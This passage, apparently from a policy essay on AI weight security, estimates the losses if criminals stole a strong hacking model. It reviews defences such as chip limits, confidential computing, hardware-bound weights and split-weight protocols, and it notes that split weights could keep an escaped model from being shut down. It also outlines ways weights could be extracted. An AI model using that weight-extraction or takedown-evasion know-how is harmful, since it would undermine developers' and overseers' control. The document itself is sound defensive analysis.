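Suppose a criminal organization steals a leading closed model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, and has $10 million a year to run it and break into many companies. Unlike SL2, SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates, so the developer has to decide whether SL2 is enough. Say the rule requires SL3 if the organization could cause expected losses of more than $1 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues also use $1 billion as a benchmark. They take it from California's SB 53, where it applies to a single incident.

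Two GB300 racks would run 140 to 750 agents based on a leading model, and this calculation uses 330, roughly the geometric mean. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per break-in, so an agent working nonstop at that pace could make 569 attempts a year. The model succeeded every time on AISI's undefended network, but for real companies the calculation assumes, using invented figures, that 1% of attempts succeed and that each success causes $200,000 in losses.

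expected losses = 330 agents × 569 attempts × 1% × $200,000 ≈ $375 million a year

Over two years, the cost of running fixed weights might fall as little as 2-fold or as much as 12-fold.

| | Agents | Expected losses a year | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 330 (140–750) | $375 million ($160–850 million) | SL2 |
| After two years, slow fall in cost | 660 (280–1,500) | $750 million ($320 million–1.7 billion) | SL2, but SL3 near the top of the range |
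| After two years, fast fall in cost | 4,000 (1,700–9,000) | $4.5 billion ($1.9–10 billion) | SL3 |

The developer has to choose the security level in advance, using the later figures. SL2 is still just enough if running cost falls slowly, but the developer needs SL3 from the start if it falls fast.

But these are total losses, including those the organization could have caused without the stolen model. If an open-weight model of equal ability appears six and a half months after the theft, only the losses in those months are attributable to the theft. They come to about $220 million if running costs fall slowly and $290 million if they fall quickly, both well under the limit. In this example, how fast costs fall affects the required security level only if open-weight models stop keeping up.

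Other inputs matter too. Each row of the next table starts from today's $375 million and changes one input. The row for falling costs gives losses after two years instead of today.

| Input | Range | Expected losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate against real companies | 0.1–10% | $38 million–3.8 billion |
| Chips the organization can get | H200s or GB300s | $28–375 million |
| Fall in cost over two years | 2- to 12-fold | $750 million–4.5 billion |
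| V4 Pro agents per agent of the closed model | 57 to 11 | $160–850 million |

The success rate affects the result most, and it does not depend on running cost. Among the inputs that affect the number of agents, access to new chips matters most. The size of the organization's staff may also limit losses. If it had enough people to exploit only 3,000 break-ins a year, losses would stop at $600 million however many agents it ran.

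At a 10% success rate, losses would exceed $2 billion in the six and a half months before open-weight models caught up. Nobody has measured the success rate against alert companies well enough to rule out 10%, so SL3 is the safer choice for this model. It is also a realistic demand, since Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have already committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates.

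### Limits on access to chips

Defenders can also try to make a stolen model more expensive to run. One measure of their success, worked out here, is the thief's cost per agent-hour divided by the developer's. The ratio is about 1 for a thief with the same hardware and equally good software. It is about 13 for a thief who can get only H200s while the developer uses GB300 racks. A ratio of 13 would cut the criminal organization's 330 agents to about 25.

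This advantage shrinks as costs fall. If the thief's costs fell 3.5-fold a year, the organization could afford 330 agents again after about two years. If they fell 1.4-fold a year, it would take seven or eight years.

Keeping good chips from a small operation is hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* discusses whether inspectors should monitor data centers with more than 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. The organization's two GB300 racks do as much 8-bit arithmetic as roughly 360 H100s, so they would fall below even the lowest of those thresholds. Identity checks by cloud companies would be more likely to work, but Ord expects such checks, along with export controls and data center monitoring, to become less effective as more companies become able to supply inference.

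### Weights tied to particular hardware

With confidential computing, the developer encrypts the weights, and a key service releases the key only to hardware that can prove it is running approved code. The hardware proves this by signing a record of its software, which the service checks. A thief who copies only the encrypted file can't run the model, however many chips they have.

Security specialists rate this approach highly. Experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025).

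According to *CloakLM*, it adds a delay of about 10% to 20% and leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory. The hardware controls which programs may read them, but someone who can probe the chip itself might get around that. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this weakness by calculating with data while it is still encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it isn't yet practical at the scale of AI inference.

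*CloakLM* proposes scrambling the layout of the weights in memory. The method's stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy", and it offers no protection against an attacker who controls the server's operating system.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes building a model's weights into the chip and estimates that this would raise the cost of extracting them from about $1,000 to more than $50,000. That might protect a small specialized model, but $50,000 is half a percent of the criminal organization's yearly budget. An attacker with the chip could also recover the weights by recording and analyzing its power use, which follows repeatable patterns because the weights are fixed. An attacker who stole the chip might not need to extract the weights, since the chip is already built to run the model.

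All of these methods make it harder to get usable weights, but they don't make the model more expensive to run if a thief gets the weights anyway.

### Weights held in parts

Another approach is to prevent anyone from holding a complete set of weights. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider a model that many participants run together, each holding a few of its layers. An attacker could collect every part by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, neighboring participants regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out.

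In a simplified version with single numbers, one participant multiplies by 3 and the next by 4, so together they multiply by 12. If the first doubles its number and the second halves its own, they multiply by 6 and 2, which still makes 12. An attacker who copied the 3 before the change and the 2 after it would multiply by 6 instead of 12. The real method uses large random matrices and discards each one after use.

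Long and colleagues measure the protection with an excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = compute the attacker needs to produce an equally good model ÷ compute needed to train the original

A ratio near 0 means that taking part lets the attacker get the model with very little compute, and a ratio of 1 means that it saves no compute. In tests on a version of Llama with about a billion weights, an attacker who had collected every part of the model, but at different times, could repair it with further training. This took at least 60% of the compute needed to train the model from scratch, a ratio of at least 0.6.

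If the same ratio held for a model that cost $100 million to train, the attacker would have to spend at least $60 million. That would stop the criminal organization but probably not a large state. The ratio measures the cost of rebuilding the model, so it doesn't affect how many agents the attacker could run afterward.

The overhead for legitimate users was small. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to response times, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use. During training, changing them less often added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use.

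These figures come from simulations on a single machine, and nobody has shown that they hold for a frontier model on a real network. The method also assumes that most participants are honest. An attacker who saw the same input pass through the model at both times could work out the missing change, and the ratio would fall almost to zero. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent.

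For a company that runs its model in its own data centers, the bigger weakness is that an intruder with access to the whole system could copy every part at the same moment, so that the copies fit together. The method could also make an escaped or illegal model harder to stop. Long and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, so it could help someone host a harmful service without fear of a takedown.

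### Can developers and regulators rely on the figures?

Running cost is easy to misstate, even by accident. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* recounts an estimate that a 100-million-token attack run with Claude Mythos Preview cost $12,500. The estimate priced every token as output. At the input price, the same run would cost $2,500, and discounts for cached text would lower the cost further. A developer that wanted its model to look expensive to run could price every token as output and still use only real figures.

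Regulators can limit this by having an outside tester measure the cost with published settings, on the best chips a thief could plausibly get. They can also compare the result with what the developer charges customers for the same work. When estimates differ, the rule should use the lowest credible cost, so that uncertainty leads to more protection.

A more serious worry is that a high running cost today could become an excuse for weak security. The simplest safeguard is to let running cost raise the required security level but never lower it. A model would get a minimum level based on its capabilities alone, and a higher one if the expected number of copies justified it. The case for this rule is stronger because nobody knows how thieves would behave. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, so there is no record of what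 a thief has spent on running a stolen model.

The rule can also allow for harms that need only one copy:

required level = the higher of (level for what one copy can do, level for what many copies can do)

For advice on a biological weapon, the first term determines the security level. The test budget still matters, because one copy may succeed only if it can reason for a very long time. Some groups could pay for that. Zhang estimates that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas program cost about $69 million in today's money. A test that stops at $85 per attempt would not reliably show what such a group could get from a single copy.
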